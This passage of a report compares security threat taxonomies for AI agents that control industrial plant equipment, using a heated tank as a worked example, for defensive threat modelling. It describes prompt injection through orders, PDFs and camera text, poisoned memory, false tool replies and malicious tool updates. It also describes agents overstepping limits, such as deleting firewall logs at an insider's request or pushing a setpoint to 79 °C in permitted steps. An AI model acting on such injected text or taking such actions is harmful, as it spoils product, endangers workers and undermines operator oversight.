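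A list of exactly ten also forces choices that have little to do with the threats themselves, because a new entry has to displace or absorb an old one. The order can change too. OWASP published a new edition of its separate list for language-model applications in 2026. According to *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026), the new edition reflects incident data and trends in how companies deploy the models. Excessive agency is now LLM03, but it was LLM06 in the previous edition, which Nagaraja and colleagues used, so a reference to "LLM06" is ambiguous without the year.

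The Australian Signals Directorate and partner government agencies published a broader grouping in their May 2026 guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It sorts risks into five groups and illustrates each with a scenario.

| Group | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker compromises a minor tool, inherits a purchasing agent's broad rights and approves payments |
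| Design and configuration | A support agent checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker who compromises a scheduling component can reach customer accounts |
| Behaviour | A malicious insider asks an agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them |
| Structure | Agents pass tasks back and forth until the system is overloaded, then accept false outputs and a malicious tool |
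| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one caused it |

These groups are easy to explain to a manager, but they overlap. In the behaviour scenario, an insider who isn't authorised to delete the logs gets an authorised agent to do it. This is a confused deputy, which the agencies discuss under privilege. The tank's write range also fits more than one group. An agent that can set 80 °C for a product that spoils above 78 °C has too much privilege, but the cause is a configuration error.

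The agencies advise organisations to do their own threat modelling with up-to-date taxonomies, and name OWASP's project and ATLAS as examples. They do not present the groups as a complete basis for analysis. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude most uses that involve writing setpoints.

### Four labels instead of one

In a September 2026 review, Baek and colleagues tried to avoid forcing each threat into a single class. They searched six research databases and repositories for work published from 2022 to 2026 and selected 66 studies on the security of AI agents. They excluded general attacks on language models, such as ordinary jailbreaks, unless the study involved a feature specific to agents, such as memory or tools. From each study they extracted the target, mechanism, point of entry and consequence, then merged overlapping descriptions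 into 32 threat families.

They describe each family as

*T* = ⟨*S*, *B*, *P*, *A*⟩

where each part can contain several labels:

| Part | Possible labels | The hostile delivery order |
|---|---|---|
| *S*, affected surface | Goal and state; reasoning and planning; memory and knowledge; action and tools; policy and logic; infrastructure; supply chain; governance and oversight | Reasoning and planning; action and tools |
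| *B*, boundary | Human–agent; agent–agent; agent–tool or service; agent–environment; interfaces with infrastructure, supply chain and governance | Agent–tool |
| *P*, violated property | Integrity of the goal, of knowledge, of actions and authorisation, or of trust; oversight and accountability; confidentiality; availability; physical safety | Integrity of the goal, and of actions and authorisation; arguably physical safety |
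| *A*, architecture tested | Single agent, or one of several arrangements of multiple agents | Single agent |

Separate labels preserve differences that a single axis would hide. Baek and colleagues compare two published attacks that both pass through messages between agents. One changes the agents' answers, while the other extracts personal data. Sorting threats only by boundary would group these attacks together, even though a defence that protects the data might not protect the answers.

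Unlike the other parts, the fourth records where researchers have tested a threat. A new attack on a team of plant agents, however dangerous, would have no label under *A* until researchers tested it.

The boundary label also omits who or what produced the data, which a plant needs to know. Baek and colleagues use "agent–tool" for anything a tool returns. A customer's order and a PLC reading would therefore get the same label if the agent fetched both through tools, although the plant has much better reason to trust the PLC.

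More importantly, the labels do not show the order of events in an attack. Suppose that in one attack, a tool's false reply leads the agent to save a false note, while in another, a false note already in memory leads the agent to misuse a tool. Both could be labelled "memory and knowledge", "action and tools" and "agent–tool", but checking tool replies would prevent only the first attack. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not record sequence or cause.

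Physical safety is one of their eight properties, and they note that an authorised action can still be unsafe. But they apply the physical safety label to only one of the 26 families in their functional and interaction groups, "cyber-physical exploitation". They do not apply it to tool misuse, presumably because most of the tools in the research handle files and messages rather than physical equipment such as heaters.

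### Two schemes closer to industry

The University West team built the classification in *Investigation of Cybersecurity Bottlenecks of AI Agents in Industrial Automation* from research on industry, keeping 46 articles from the 339 records it found. Two authors coded each article independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Baek and colleagues do not mention such a check when describing their method.

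The team sorted the problems it found into four groups:

| Group | Problems |
|---|---|
| Data | False data injection, replay attacks, poor sensor integrity |
| Model | Adversarial attacks, overfitting, misclassification |
| Communication | Delays, floods of traffic, insecure communication |
| System | Decision drift, unintended actions, exploitation of the language model |

The groups roughly follow the path of information through a plant, and an engineer could use them to divide up the work. But they mix attacks, such as replay, with ordinary faults, such as delays and overfitting (when a model learns its training examples too closely), and none covers operators who approve bad requests.

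The study then applies STRIDE in a table with one row for each threat type and its remedy. For repudiation, for example, the threat is that nobody can trace an agent's actions, and the remedy is a timestamped log with the agent's identity. The rows describe the whole system, so they do not show which connection needs which remedy.

Two of the rows are also hard to distinguish. The table lists fake sensor data sent to the agents under spoofing, and sensor readings manipulated by adversarial attacks under tampering. Spoofing usually means that the sender is false, and tampering that the content has been altered. Connecting a device that impersonates a tank's thermometer is spoofing, while changing the real thermometer's reading on its way to the agent is tampering. The remedies differ, because a plant can detect the false device by checking its identity, but that check would not reveal that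 someone had heated or cooled a genuine thermometer.

A summary table in the same study uses yet another scheme. It lists replay attacks under availability, although the text describes them as damaging data integrity. It also lists prompt injection under confidentiality, but an injection that spoils a batch may not reveal any information.

Nagaraja and colleagues' April 2026 model is more systematic. It describes one ground robot, an edge server (a local computer that directs the robot) and a language model in the cloud. They draw one trust boundary around the server and another around the robot. The language model is outside both because the robot's owner does not control it, and they never assume its output is safe.

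Analysts then look for three kinds of threat at each place where data crosses a boundary. They take conventional threats, such as stolen passwords, from ATT&CK; adversarial threats, such as images designed to fool a vision system, from ATLAS; and conversational threats, such as prompt injection, from OWASP's list for language-model applications.

| Crossing | What passes through | Example of a threat |
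|---|---|---|
| User and server | Instructions and status reports | Someone logs in with a stolen password and gives a harmful instruction |
| Server and cloud model | Context and plans | An intruder replaces a safe plan |
| External camera and server | Video | Written text in the camera's view becomes an instruction |
| External services and the server or cloud model | Maps, weather, reference material | A false entry says obstacle avoidance is suspended |
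| Server and robot | Commands, status, sensor data | An intruder replays an old command that is no longer safe |
| Robot and surroundings | Movement and observation | Misleading signs or patches fool the sensors |

The same crossing can face all three kinds of threat, as the wireless link between server and robot does. If a company assigned conventional threats to its network team and conversational ones to its AI team, both teams would work on that link, and either could assume that the other had secured it.

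The researchers also traced three attacks from entry to the robot's movement, showing the order of steps, which Baek and colleagues' labels do not. In one, the cloud model queries an outside service while planning. The service returns a false safety policy, the model includes it in the plan, and the server sends the resulting commands to the robot. The server has no record of the query. A plant could have the same problem if its cloud model can search the web without going through the host application.

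In all three attacks, nothing between the language model and the robot independently checks whether a plan is safe. This is partly because the researchers modeled the system without a separate safety controller like the scanner beside the tank's arm. They also left out poisoned training data, teams of robots, and attackers who already have privileged access. The threat model is an analysis on paper, so it shows where to look for attacks but not how often they would succeed.

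### A threat model for the tank

The same method works for the tank. Suppose the host application runs on the business network, the language model runs in a vendor's cloud, and the MCP server sits on the control network next to the PLC. Leaving out the robot arm, the data flows are:

1. A customer's order goes to the host application.
2. The operator gives the host application a goal and answers its approval prompts.
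3. The host application sends the context to the language model and receives tool calls.
4. The host application saves notes in the agent's memory and reads them back.
5. The host application sends setpoints to the MCP server and receives readings and error messages.
6. The MCP server passes setpoints to the PLC and collects readings from it.
7. The PLC reads the thermometer and switches the heater.

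The safety trip has its own sensor and exchanges no data with any of these.

One trust boundary encloses the host application and the agent's memory, and another encloses the MCP server and the PLC. Flows 4 and 6 stay inside a boundary, and the other five cross a boundary. The crossings for orders (flow 1) and setpoints (flow 5) are examples of how to derive the threats.

The order crossing involves a customer, a data flow and a process. Under STRIDE's rules, two threat types apply to the customer, three to the data flow and six to the process, so there are 11 questions to answer.

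| Element | Threat type | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Spoofing | Someone sends an order from a customer's e-mail account |
| Customer | Repudiation | A customer denies having asked for 79 °C |
| Order | Tampering | Someone changes the temperature in a genuine order |
| Order | Information disclosure | A rival reads the order |
| Order | Denial of service | Orders stop arriving, and the agent heats for yesterday's schedule |
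| Host application | Spoofing | A false host application collects the plant's orders |
| Host application | Tampering | A sentence in an order changes the agent's plan |
| Host application | Repudiation | The log does not show which order led to a new setpoint |
| Host application | Information disclosure | An order gets the agent to include the recipe in its reply |
| Host application | Denial of service | A huge order fills the context, and heating starts late |
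| Host application | Elevation of privilege | A customer gets the setpoint changed through the agent |

Some rows in a threat taxonomy describe the same event in different ways. For example, a hostile order sent from a stolen e-mail account involves spoofing, tampering and elevation of privilege. The repetition is useful because each row suggests a different remedy. The plant could verify the sender, keep order text out of the agent's instructions, or stop orders from authorising temperature changes.

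**Setpoints.** Six threat types apply to the host application here, three to the flow and six to the MCP server, which makes 15 questions. Five of the six about the host application repeat those from the order crossing, so ten remain. The spoofing question differs because an impostor would now be sending setpoints instead of collecting orders.

| Element | Threat type | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
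| Host application | Spoofing | Another program uses the host application's login to send 79 °C |
| Setpoint or reading | Tampering | Someone changes 70 to 79 on the way |
| Setpoint or reading | Information disclosure | A rival learns the recipe from the setpoints |
| Setpoint or reading | Denial of service | The tank has cooled to 62 °C to save energy, and the command to reheat it is lost |
| MCP server | Spoofing | A false server reports success but passes nothing to the PLC |
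| MCP server | Tampering | Someone widens the permitted range |
| MCP server | Repudiation | The log shows the agent's identity but not whose text it acted on |
| MCP server | Information disclosure | Error messages reveal the permitted range |
| MCP server | Denial of service | Too many requests delay an urgent correction |
| MCP server | Elevation of privilege | The agent uses a tool for alarm limits that the vendor left switched on |

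The next step is to work out how each threat would affect the product. The lost command would do no damage at first, but the robot might start filling drums with product that is eight degrees too cold. The widened range is more serious because the agent could then request 90 °C, although the alarm would sound at 85 °C. A request for 79 °C, which triggers no alarm, is still the worst of the three for the batch.

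Several rows in both tables end with a request for 79 °C. A 77 °C cap in the MCP server would block all of these requests unless the attacker had also changed the cap. The plant would not have to identify the hostile sentence, the stolen account or the altered setpoint. Drawing the diagram before buying a filter for any one threat can reveal a control like this that works against several.

STRIDE doesn't cover harm that occurs without an attacker, so the analyst also has to ask at each crossing whether an honest person or a working agent could send something harmful. At the order crossing, a customer might ask for 79 °C because another of the plant's products needs it. At the operator's crossing, the agent might misread "bring it up ten degrees", or a tired operator might approve a bad request. The taxonomy needs a seventh threat type, misjudgement, to cover these cases.

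In the finished taxonomy, each threat has one or more types, a physical result, and a single crossing, which is where it first enters. Recording only one crossing per threat lets the plant count incidents by crossing without counting any twice.

| Threat | Enters with | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence in an order asks for 79 °C | Orders | Tampering, elevation of privilege | Spoiled batch, no alarm |
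| Someone changes a setpoint from 70 to 79 °C | Setpoints | Tampering | Spoiled batch, no alarm |
| The command to reheat the tank is lost | Setpoints | Denial of service | Late or cold batch |
| The agent misreads "ten degrees" | Operator's instructions | Misjudgement | Spoiled batch, no alarm |
| A tired operator approves 79 °C | Operator's instructions | Misjudgement | Spoiled batch, no alarm |
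| Someone makes the thermometer read nine degrees low | Thermometer readings | Tampering | Spoiled batch, no alarm |

The table does not yet cover the contractor's note because the diagram has no flow for maintenance notes. If the agent reads them, an engineer has to add that flow and ask the same 11 questions about the contractor, the note and the host application, plus the question about misjudgement. If the agent directed the robot arm, the diagram would also need a flow for that, and the possible results would include injury to a worker.

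## How the taxonomies compare

A useful threat taxonomy has a class for every threat a plant is likely to face, with boundaries clear enough that two engineers classifying the same incident separately would usually choose the same class. It should cover injured workers, spoiled batches and tired operators as well as stolen data, and knowing a threat's class should help someone decide what to do. None of the taxonomies described so far does all of this, and for most of them nobody appears to have measured whether engineers agree.

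### Agreement between analysts

Suppose two engineers classify the same 100 incidents and choose the same class for 70 of them. Some of those matches are luck, especially if both engineers use one class much more than the others. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each engineer uses each class. If chance alone would produce 30 matches, then

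*κ* = (0.70 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

Kappa can also be low when agreement is high. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that it drops when one category dominates, which is normal in security work. If each engineer puts 95 of the 100 incidents under tampering and five under misjudgement, they would match on an average of 90.5 by chance, so 92 matches would give a kappa of only 0.16. A plant should therefore look at the raw agreement too.

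The best figure for coder agreement on attacks against AI agents comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026). The paper sorts 284 attacks from 98 sources into eight classes by the mechanism that makes each attack work. Before settling their differences, two coders chose the same class for 78.6 per cent of 159 attacks, a kappa of 0.75.

The kappa covers only attacks that both coders identified, so it leaves out a larger disagreement about what counts as one attack. One coder listed 280 attacks and the other 251, and only 164 of the 367 distinct attacks were on both lists. A plant would have the same difficulty. If a false maintenance note led to a false memory and then a spoiled batch, one engineer might record a single incident and another might record three.

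*CTI2TTP* (2026) reports inter-annotator agreement (kappa) of 0.74 and 0.76 on two datasets for MITRE's ATT&CK. The annotators decided whether each sentence in a threat report described a given technique. Those reports were not about industrial control systems, and a specialist's written report is probably easier to label than an incident that plant staff only partly understand.

There appears to be no published kappa, a measure of agreement between coders, for STRIDE, ATT&CK for ICS, OWASP's agentic list, the government guidance of May 2026 or Baek and colleagues' labels. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts threats by seven layers of an agent and four timescales. Chu did all the coding alone and leaves a formal test of agreement to future work.

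Overlapping definitions are one likely cause of disagreement. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 candidate classes for OWASP's list of language-model risks. Human checks suggested that 93 per cent of the prompt-injection labels were right, but only 31 per cent of the labels for "hidden context exposure", the revealing of a model's hidden instructions. Many real incidents involve both, because an attacker who has read those instructions can write a better injection.

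Lambros and Wilson applied the same classes to 46 incidents involving agents and reproduced only 26 per cent of the existing labels. The sample is small and the classes were not designed for agents, but the result suggests that engineers should not expect one team's labels to match another's.

### Five cases

The table applies seven schemes to five cases from earlier sections:

- A PDF contains a hidden instruction, and the assistant switches on a pump.
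- An attacker replays an old temperature recording to hide that the tank is overheating.
- A misled agent raises the tank's setpoint from 70 to 79 °C in permitted steps.
- An agent tries to save a plant with a leaking drum and makes it shut down sooner.
- An operator approves 79 °C after 39 sensible requests.

The entries are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably change some of them.

| Scheme | Hidden PDF instruction | Replayed temperature | Setpoint drift | Leaking drum | Worn-down operator |
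|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Tampering; elevation of privilege | Spoofing or tampering | Elevation of privilege | None | None |
| ATT&CK for ICS | Impair process control, for the pump command only | Unauthorized message | Impair process control | None | None |
| OWASP's agentic list | Goal hijack; tool misuse | Memory and context poisoning, loosely | Goal hijack; tool misuse | Rogue agents, loosely | Human-agent trust exploitation, if the agent was misled |
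| Government guidance | Privilege; behaviour | No clear group | Privilege; design and configuration | Behaviour | No clear group |
| University West's groups | System | Data | System | System | None |
| Baek and colleagues | Instruction hijacking | Environmental manipulation; cyber-physical exploitation | Privilege escalation; governance evasion | Cyber-physical exploitation | Approval manipulation; oversight degradation |
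| Truong-Le and colleagues | Prompt injection | Tool attacks, if the recording comes through a tool | Prompt injection or goal manipulation | None | None |

Three of the schemes have no class for the leaking drum because they cover only attacks. Truong-Le and colleagues explicitly exclude ordinary model errors. OWASP's "rogue agents" is a poor fit, since the agent was still pursuing its assigned task. University West's "unintended actions", in its system group, fits better. Baek and colleagues' class has "exploitation" in its name, but it also fits because it includes unsafe physical actions that result from bad planning.

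The worn-down operator is hard to classify because most of these schemes describe what happens to software. Even OWASP's class applies only when something exploits the operator's trust, whereas 39 legitimate requests are enough to tire someone. Baek and colleagues come closest to covering this case with oversight degradation, which includes excessive alerts and approval requests.

The replayed temperature has the opposite problem because it fits more than one category. Baek and colleagues list sensor manipulation under both environmental manipulation and cyber-physical exploitation, and a recording that came through the MCP server would also count as a manipulated tool response. The choice matters because only cyber-physical exploitation carries their physical safety label, so an engineer who filed the case under environmental manipulation would not be reminded that someone could get hurt.

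The taxonomies put setpoint drift in several classes because each step is permitted and the steps do harm only in combination. Chu's timescales help because they separate drift, which takes place within one session, from a false note in the agent's memory, which could spoil a batch weeks later. The plant would have to watch for the two over different periods, and Chu argues that schemes organised by type of attack hide this difference.

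Chu also offers a proof that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. This is a reason to have several detectors, although a cap on the tank's setpoint works without detecting the attack.

Most of the classes in the table also don't show how severe the result is. ATT&CK for ICS is the main exception, since its "Impact" tactic includes damage to property and the loss of safety functions. ATLAS has an "Impact" category too, but the definition in *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of attacks on exposed language-model servers, mentions harm to AI systems and data, not to equipment or workers.

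### From a class to a countermeasure

A threat can be correctly classified but described too vaguely to act on. In an industrial case study, *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a team using STRIDE documented 27 threats, 15 of them without enough detail to be usable. For instance, the team agreed that a phone could be hacked but did not discuss how. A team using eSTRIDE, a variant that steers analysts towards fewer threats, documented 13, all of them usable. With only one team per method, the study is weak evidence about which method is better, but it shows that a long list may contain no more useful entries than a short one. At the tank, "tampering with the setpoint" would be similarly vague if the entry did not specify the connection and the method.

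*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists 38 threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol and groups them by the kind of countermeasure each one needs, such as cleaning up tool descriptions or verifying a server's identity. A buyer can use the list to check what a security product covers. The paper compares five products with the list and states that together they cover at most 18 of the 38 threats, but its own table shows only ten covered. None of the products covered indirect prompt injection or gradual changes in an agent's plans.

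A threat list can also lead to a change in design. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) pairs the relevant threats from OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications with mitigations. In its design, agents cannot write to equipment themselves and instead pass the job to a "playbook", a fixed workflow that people have reviewed and tested. At the tank, the agent could start a playbook that reheats the batch to its recipe temperature, but could not choose 79 °C.

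Researchers often don't know whether such remedies work. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 published links between an attack and a safeguard. Researchers had directly tested 278 of them and found strong protection in only 32. Most of the 452 safeguards were meant to prevent or detect attacks. Only two dealt with recovery after an incident, which is a serious gap for a plant that has to resume production.

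### Crosswalks between the catalogues

A crosswalk is a table that matches entries in one scheme to entries in another. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), released in September, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS. A copy of the project's description on pkgstats' *genai security crosswalk* lists the IEC 62443 industrial security standards among those frameworks. An engineer could therefore start from "tool misuse" and look up related requirements for control systems.

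Mapping one framework to another can also reveal gaps. *AIUC-1* (OWASP, 2026) compares OWASP's agentic list with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and identifies eight areas where the standard may need new or expanded requirements, including agent identity and the containment of running agents.

However, a match in a crosswalk may be loose. In Shen and colleagues' crosswalk, each of the 38 threats matches at least one class in OWASP's agentic list, and seven match two. Yet they say three of these threats have no OWASP equivalent, including the "rug pull", a malicious update to a legitimate tool. In their table, the rug pull is under supply-chain vulnerabilities, which is correct but too broad for an engineer to learn from it that today's tool description should be compared with last month's.

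The match with ATT&CK is worse. Shen and colleagues note that a poisoned tool description would have to go under "Supply Chain Compromise", a class meant for attacks that work quite differently. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025) maps only nine agent threats to STRIDE and ATFAA, which is an easier task.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scores 16 frameworks against a list of 193 threats to AI agents instead of matching the frameworks' entries. It counts a threat as covered if a framework gives at least moderate guidance on it.

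| Framework | Threats covered |
|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic security work | 65.3% |
| ATFAA, with its companion SHIELD | 62.2% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% |
| NIST's AI risk framework | 48.7% |

These scores depend heavily on how the study divided the threats. Its list has 34 items on data leakage and only seven on injection, so a framework that ignored injection would lose less than four percentage points. None of the nine categories is physical harm, so a high score is weak evidence that a framework suits an industrial plant.

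Strong guidance was also rare, and even OWASP's material received the top score for only 14.5 per cent of the threats. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) similarly finds OWASP's lists useful for testing and threat modelling but too narrow, lacking in detail about how attacks appear, and hard to turn into controls. Cisco was promoting its own framework, but the overlapping classes in the five-case table support part of its criticism.

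Lambros and Wilson compared two rankings of the risks on OWASP's list, one by about 29 practitioners and one based on counts of recorded incidents. Both researchers help lead the OWASP project, so they had little reason to make the list look bad. Agreement between the rankings, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in rank more than small ones, was only 0.20, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.57.

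The experts ranked prompt injection first, but it ranked twelfth in the incident data. They ranked poisoned memory fourth and attacks on MCP tools seventh, while both ranked sixteenth in the incident data. Lambros and Wilson suggest that the last two threats are too new to have left many public records. A plant with an agent should probably rely on the experts' ranking here, since very few plants have had such agents long enough to report an incident.

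### What researchers have tested

A threat may appear in every catalogue even if no one has tried it on a working agent. The 22 attack studies that Baek and colleagues reviewed concentrate on prompts, memory and tools. Fewer dealt with human oversight, attacks that persist across sessions, or physical effects, and none targeted an industrial control system. Sixteen studies tested single agents and six tested teams. Seven of the 22 also tested a defence.

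Baek and colleagues also examined 11 benchmarks, ten of which test single agents. SafeAgentBench, the closest to plant work, gives agents 750 tasks in a simulated physical environment with ten categories of hazard. AgentLAB tests agents on long tasks, with 644 attack cases. In its memory test, an attacker plants false information in one interaction and tries to exploit it in a later one.

Chu, whose survey runs to April 2026, found no benchmark for attacks that persist between sessions. AgentLAB appears to be an exception, so the size of a gap depends partly on which papers a reviewer includes. Baek and colleagues included only studies that had released some of their materials, and they say the gaps describe those studies, not the whole field. Ten of the 11 benchmarks also come from the 22 studies, so the two counts are not independent evidence.

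The requirement to release materials may have made industrial research look scarcer than it is, because companies are often reluctant to publish details of their control systems. NRT-Bench, which covers attacks on agents running a simulated nuclear plant, is not among the 22. On the other hand, Truong-Le and colleagues found a similar concentration using different selection rules. Of their 284 attacks, 70 involved tools and 57 prompt injection, while only 11 involved the agent's goals and planning. They warn that these counts reflect what researchers have studied, not how common or serious the attacks are.

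Even the successful attacks may have achieved quite different things. Baek and colleagues distinguish three results, which at the tank would look like this:

| Result | At the tank |
|---|---|
| Model compromise | The model writes that the batch needs 79 °C |
| Agent compromise | The agent requests a setpoint of 79 °C |
| System impact | The product reaches 79 °C |

An attack's "success rate" means different things in different benchmarks. NRT-Bench and PLCBench measured the effect on a simulated process, but many agent benchmarks stop once the model has chosen a tool or written a forbidden answer. The rates from those benchmarks don't measure how often an attack would spoil a batch, because a range check or an operator might still stop the attack.

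### The worker in Industry 5.0 surveys

Industry 5.0 emphasises workers' well-being, and surveys of its security cover people more than agent taxonomies do. *Cybersecurity in Industry 5.0* (2024) organises threats by technology and includes equipment that agent taxonomies rarely mention.

| Technology | Examples of attacks |
|---|---|
| Collaborative robots | Changing calibration or controller settings; misusing a shutdown button in a web application |
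| Exoskeletons | Reading their data without permission; flooding them with messages |
| Sensors of physical and mental strain | Replaying old readings; impersonating the sensor or server |
| Brain-machine interfaces | Revealing private information; backdoors |

This adds a worker's body and private data to what a plant must protect. It also suggests combined attacks that an agent taxonomy might miss. For example, if a plant used strain sensors to decide when an operator was too tired to approve setpoints, an attacker could replay the morning's readings to keep a tired operator on duty while the agent's requests piled up.

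The survey also concludes that existing industrial frameworks, including NIST's guide to OT security, are not ready for Industry 5.0. This conclusion is only partly convincing, because the survey faults the frameworks for neglecting well-being, the green transition and mass customisation, and a guide to securing controllers can be good without covering those subjects.

*Cybersecurity for Industry 5.0* (2024) reviewed 18 papers and found that 39 per cent were conceptual and only 22 per cent experimental. It treats human error mainly as a matter of training, access control and usable design. It warns that complicated procedures lead people to find workarounds. Clicking "always accept" on an approval prompt is one such workaround. But awareness training would probably do little to stop an operator from following wrong advice from a usually reliable agent, because experts become complacent too.

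Both surveys date from 2024, before vendors began connecting many language-model agents to plant equipment. They help identify who could be harmed and how, but an engineer would still need an agent taxonomy to find how a malicious document could cause that harm.

### One merged taxonomy or several

A single merged taxonomy would give everyone the same vocabulary and let plants compare their incidents, but it would be difficult to build and maintain. A short list would have classes as broad as "system", while a list as long as the 193 threats would be slow to use and probably produce more disagreement. The merged taxonomy would also go out of date whenever a source catalogue changed, and MITRE and OWASP both renamed or renumbered entries in 2026.

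Analysts find more threats when they use several schemes separately, because each one prompts different questions. STRIDE makes them check every connection, ATT&CK for ICS describes what intruders do to equipment, and OWASP's list covers poisoned memory and misplaced trust. But the same threat will appear under several names, so a plant that counted every entry would overestimate how many threats it faces.

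A reasonable compromise is for a plant to search for threats with several published schemes and record them in one short list of its own. The list for the tank in the previous section, which adds misjudgement to STRIDE's six types, can hold all five cases. The PDF and leaking drum cases need connections that the tank does not have.

| Case | Enters with | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden PDF instruction | E-mail attachment | Tampering, elevation of privilege | Pump starts |
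| Replayed temperature | Thermometer readings | Tampering | Overheated batch |
| Setpoint drift | The text that misled the agent | Tampering, elevation of privilege | Spoiled batch, no alarm |
| Leaking drum | The language model's tool calls | Misjudgement | Earlier shutdown |
| Worn-down operator | The operator's approvals | Misjudgement | Spoiled batch, no alarm |

The point of entry separates the last two cases, which the type alone would not. This distinction leads to different remedies: a better check on the agent's proposals for one, and fewer or clearer approval prompts for the other.

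Nobody has tested whether engineers would agree on these labels either, but a plant could test this in an afternoon. Two engineers would separately list and classify the incidents in the same 50 log extracts, then compare how many incidents both had found and how often they chose the same type. If they often disagreed about whether an incident was spoofing or tampering, the plant could rewrite the definitions or merge the two types. Merging would raise agreement, but the merged type would no longer show whether the plant needs to verify the sender or protect the message.
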